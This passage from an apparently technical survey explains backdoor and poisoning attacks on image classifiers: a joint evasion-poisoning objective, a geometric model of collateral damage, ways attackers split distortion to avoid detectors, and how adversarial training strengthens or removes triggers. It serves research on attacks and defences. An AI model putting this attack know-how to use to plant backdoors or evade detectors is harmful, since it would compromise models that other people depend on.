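Deep networks also seem to represent a trigger as a single direction in their internal activations. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, studied image classifiers that process a picture as a sequence of small squares. They found the direction for each network by averaging how the trigger changed its activations. Removing each network's direction from its weights cut the triggers' average success rate across 33 backdoored networks from 97.7% to 6.7%, while normal accuracy fell only from 82.8% to 82.0%. Finding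 the direction required knowing the trigger, and defenders usually don't know it.

Some models respond to trigger-like patterns that nobody planted, which *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) calls natural backdoors. Adversarial training on ImageNet gave only partial protection. At small training budgets, a search still found patterns that worked more than 70% of the time. At the largest budget, the patterns had to be bigger than typical planted triggers.

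### One objective for three attacks

Pang and colleagues wrote evasion, poisoning and backdoors as versions of one problem. Let x₀ be an input that the attacker wants the model to misclassify as t, and let θ₀ be the clean model's parameters. The attacker looks for new parameters θ and an altered input x that

minimise over θ the average of [ min over x of L(x, t; θ) ]

subject to two limits. The altered input must stay within ε of x₀, and the predictions on other inputs must differ from the clean model's by at most δ on average. The formula contains three aims:

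- **Efficacy:** the model gives the wrong answer t.
- **Fidelity:** the altered input still resembles the original.
- **Specificity:** other inputs keep their answers.

An attacker can't achieve all three perfectly, because causing the error requires changing the input or the model. The problem becomes targeted evasion when δ is zero, since the model is unchanged, and targeted poisoning when ε is zero, since the input is unchanged. If one perturbation has to work on every target input and t is always the same class, the result is a backdoor.

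In this formula, the input perturbation and the retraining both lower the same loss, computed with the attacker's label. The formula for adversarial training is similar, except that its perturbation raises the loss that training is meant to lower. Pang and colleagues solved the problem approximately by alternating between PGD on the input and retraining the model on a mixture of ordinary data and copies of the altered input. The process usually converged in fewer than 20 rounds.

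### Why moving the input a little saves so much

In the linear example, halving the shift in the constant halved the range of scores that changed label. With a flexible network, the attacker can change the labels of fewer other inputs, because poisoning can create a bulge in the boundary just large enough to include the target.

Pang and colleagues modelled this bulge as a cap sliced off a sphere in d dimensions. Suppose the boundary near the target is flat and lies at distance h from it. If the input is unchanged, the cap needs a height of h to reach the target. The cap's radius of curvature, r, depends on how sharply the network can bend its boundary. Every input inside the cap changes label, so if inputs are spread evenly there, the collateral damage is proportional to the cap's volume.

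When h is much smaller than r, the base of the cap has a radius of about √(2rh). The base has d − 1 dimensions, so the volume is proportional to

(√(2rh))ᵈ⁻¹ × h

For a fixed r, this grows like h raised to the power (d + 1)/2. If the attacker moves the input a fraction z of the way to the boundary, the cap needs a height of only (1 − z)h, and the share of its volume that remains is

(1 − z)^((d+1)/2)

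| Dimensions | Volume left after moving the input 10% of the way | Volume left after moving it 50% of the way |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 35% |
| 3 | 81% | 25% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.07% |
| 50 | 7% | 0.000002% |

In 50 dimensions, an attacker who makes a tenth of the usual input change therefore avoids 93% of the collateral damage. Likewise, a tiny bulge can replace a large part of the input change. Pang and colleagues proved that, in this model, the fraction of collateral damage avoided always exceeds the fraction of the usual input change made.

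### Measured effects on four data sets

Pang and colleagues tested the joint attack on CIFAR-10, a 20-class subset of ImageNet, photographs of skin lesions from seven diseases, and images of 43 kinds of traffic sign. For each data set, they picked 1,000 test images and gave each a random wrong class as its target. They measured the input change relative to what evasion alone needed, and the collateral damage relative to what poisoning alone caused.

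On traffic signs, allowing 5% of the input change used by evasion alone cut collateral damage by more than 48% compared with poisoning alone. On CIFAR-10, accepting 10% of the collateral damage caused by poisoning alone cut the input change by 37% compared with evasion alone. These trade-offs favor the attacker, but much less than the cap model would predict for inputs with thousands of pixel values. Fitting the model's formula to each result gives about 25 dimensions for traffic signs and about 4 for CIFAR-10. Much of the gap is probably because real images are not spread evenly through pixel space.

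The absolute reductions in damage were also small, because poisoning alone did little harm. At a required confidence of 0.9, it lowered accuracy on traffic signs by 0.27 percentage points, so halving that loss preserved little more than a tenth of a point. The largest drop was 3.83 points, on the ImageNet subset.

The joint attack also produced more confident errors. On skin lesions, when the input change and the collateral damage were both held to a fifth of their usual values, average confidence in the wrong class was about 0.25 for evasion alone, 0.4 for poisoning alone and above 0.8 for the two together. Pang and colleagues describe this as mutual amplification.

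That description may overstate the interaction, because confidences do not simply add up. Suppose the clean model gave the wrong class a confidence of 0.05, or odds of 1 to 19. Raising the confidence to 0.25 with one attack multiplies those odds by about 6.3, and raising it to 0.4 with the other multiplies them by about 12.7. If the two effects were independent, together they would give odds of about 4.2 to 1, or a confidence of 0.81. The starting figure is hypothetical, and averages hide differences between images, but the calculation shows that two attacks can reach 0.8 without either making the other stronger.

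Pang and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows all the model's weights, retrains it, persuades a victim to adopt it and later supplies the altered input. They consider this realistic because many developers reuse pretrained models from sources they can't verify. Someone who can only slip a few images into a public data set has far less control over the position of the decision boundary.

These attacks are hard to defend against mainly because the attacker can divide the distortion between the input and the model. Larger changes to the input were easier to detect but made the poisoned model look more normal, so an attacker could choose a balance at which neither input checks nor model checks worked well. A detector that combined both kinds of evidence did only slightly better against attacks designed to avoid detection.

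Adversarial retraining did not solve the problem either. On the retrained skin-lesion models, ordinary PGD succeeded less than 40% of the time, but the inputs prepared together with the poisoned model succeeded almost 80% of the time, with changes one-thirtieth the size.

### Whether a backdoor helps other perturbations

In the joint attack, the attacker adjusts the model and the input to fit each other. A separate question is whether an ordinary backdoor also makes a model easier to fool for someone who doesn't know the trigger.

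The linear example suggests that this depends on the trigger. Planting the weight of −20 on x₃ reduces the margin of (2, 2) from 0.8 to about 0.19, so the classifier is much easier to fool in ℓ2 terms. But an attacker limited to changing each input by 8/255 can use x₃ to lower the score by only 0.63, far less than the full trigger does. A visible patch is like x₃ because it changes a few pixels by a large amount. A faint trigger spread over the whole image may fit inside an ordinary perturbation budget.

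Early evidence suggested that backdoors and adversarial examples are strongly connected. In *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024) ran untargeted attacks, which succeed if the network outputs any wrong class, on CIFAR-10 networks. A clean network classified the adversarial examples almost evenly across the classes, while a backdoored one put most of them in the backdoor's target class. Their internal representations in the backdoored network also resembled those of images carrying the trigger.

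Two papers from March 2026 complicate this finding. In one, Karayalçin and colleagues found a similar tendency on CIFAR-10 but not on CIFAR-100, where the network assigned about 5% or fewer of the adversarial examples to the target class for most triggers. With WaNet and another subtle trigger, the examples that were assigned to the target class moved the network's activations in roughly the same direction as the trigger did. With visible patches they mostly did not, as the linear example would suggest.

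Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, found that the backdoor's target class was among the least common results of untargeted attacks, even on CIFAR-10. PGD aimed at that class with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for three kinds of backdoor and on 22% for a fourth. They argue that a backdoor is a region in feature space that many perturbations besides the original trigger can reach.

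High success rates do not show that the backdoor created this weakness, because targeted PGD also fooled an unpoisoned network 99.6% of the time in Nakkiran's experiments. The class assigned to an adversarial example also does not show how far the attacker had to move the image. A more direct test would train matching networks with and without the backdoor and compare the smallest perturbations that fool them. Poison can reduce robustness when an attacker designs it to. *On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) cites one study that did this and another in which defenders planted a backdoor as a trap, so that evasion attacks would find it and produce adversarial examples that are easy to recognise.

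When Karayalçin and colleagues ran PGD on images that already carried the trigger, roughly 20% to 50% returned to their correct class, although CIFAR-100 has 99 classes other than the target. The perturbation had largely reversed the trigger's effect inside the network. Earlier researchers had found that this takes more PGD steps than fooling the network on a clean image.

Granziol offers a geometric reason why triggered images might be hard to move. His model is kernel regression, which predicts from an input's similarity to the training examples and describes very wide networks exactly. Suppose the poisoned examples form a tight cluster and a triggered input lies at distance r from it. If the poison raises the input's score by Δ, and similarity fades over a distance ℓ, the gradient that the poison adds at that input has length

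rΔ/ℓ²

With Δ = 1 and ℓ = 1, this is 0.5 at a distance of 0.5 but 0.01 at a distance of 0.01. The poison in effect builds a hill with a flat top, so an input near the top gets almost the full effect, but small movements barely change its score. A defender who looks for unusually steep or sharply curved scores can therefore miss a working backdoor.

### When a defence against one attack affects the other

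Adversarial training can make backdoors stronger. Weng and colleagues put a small sticker on 5% of the training images, all correctly labeled and from the target class. They then measured how often the sticker made the network predict the target class.

| Data set | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 17.2% | 67.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.1% | 99.9% |
| ImageNet | 3.9% | 65.4% |

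Their explanation is that adversarial training discourages the network from using faint patterns, so it relies more on strong evidence. A sticker that appears in only one class is strong evidence, and a small perturbation can't erase it. Weng and colleagues concluded that robustness to adversarial examples conflicts with robustness to backdoors. The meta-reviewer for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2020) preferred the narrower claim that robust models use different features, and so tend to pick up triggers that match the class label.

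Later results support the narrower claim. Gao and colleagues varied the type and size of the perturbations used in adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ training with perturbations of up to 12/255 strengthened a patch backdoor until it succeeded every time. At 16/255 the backdoor almost disappeared, but accuracy on normal images fell to about 70%. Training against small shifts in pixel positions also removed the backdoor, probably because such shifts distort the patch, and kept accuracy at about 85%.

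Triggers that cover the whole image gave the opposite pattern. Training with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 removed a blended trigger, but training against shifted pixels did not. As in the theorem of Tao and colleagues, the defence has to train against changes that can cancel the planted pattern. Since a defender rarely knows the trigger, Gao and colleagues suggest combining several kinds of perturbation. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) also reports one backdoor that succeeded every time after ordinary training but at most 5% of the time after adversarial training.

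Adversarial training may also affect other backdoor defences. Weng and colleagues found that, with adversarial training and 5% of the CIFAR-10 data poisoned, two methods of screening the training data caught only about half of the poisoned images, compared with 82% and 100% with ordinary training. A method that reconstructs the trigger after training and teaches the model to ignore it worked better with adversarial training than without it. However, the poisoned images were wrongly labelled in the ordinary set-up and correctly labelled in the adversarial one, so adversarial training may not account for the whole difference.

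Niu and colleagues used the connection between the attacks to defend against both. They generated adversarial examples for a backdoored network and retrained it on them with the correct labels. If the network's internal representations of these examples resemble those of triggered images, the retraining weakens the link between the trigger and the target class. As the backdoor fades, the procedure becomes ordinary adversarial training. Experiments by Abad and colleagues suggest a limit to this approach, because untargeted adversarial examples do not always lead to the backdoor.

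Abad and colleagues also tested repairs that made the original trigger almost useless. Afterwards, other perturbations could usually still push images into the target class, so a defender who tests only the known trigger may declare a model safe too early. However, the tests allowed changes of up to 32/255, which would also fool many networks without a backdoor.

Longer training can restore a suppressed backdoor. When 2% of the training images were poisoned, a tenfold increase in Granziol's penalty on large input gradients cut the trigger's success rate from 82% to 7%, but it also lowered normal accuracy from 81% to 75%. Training five times as long brought accuracy back up to 79% and the trigger's success rate back up to 71%.
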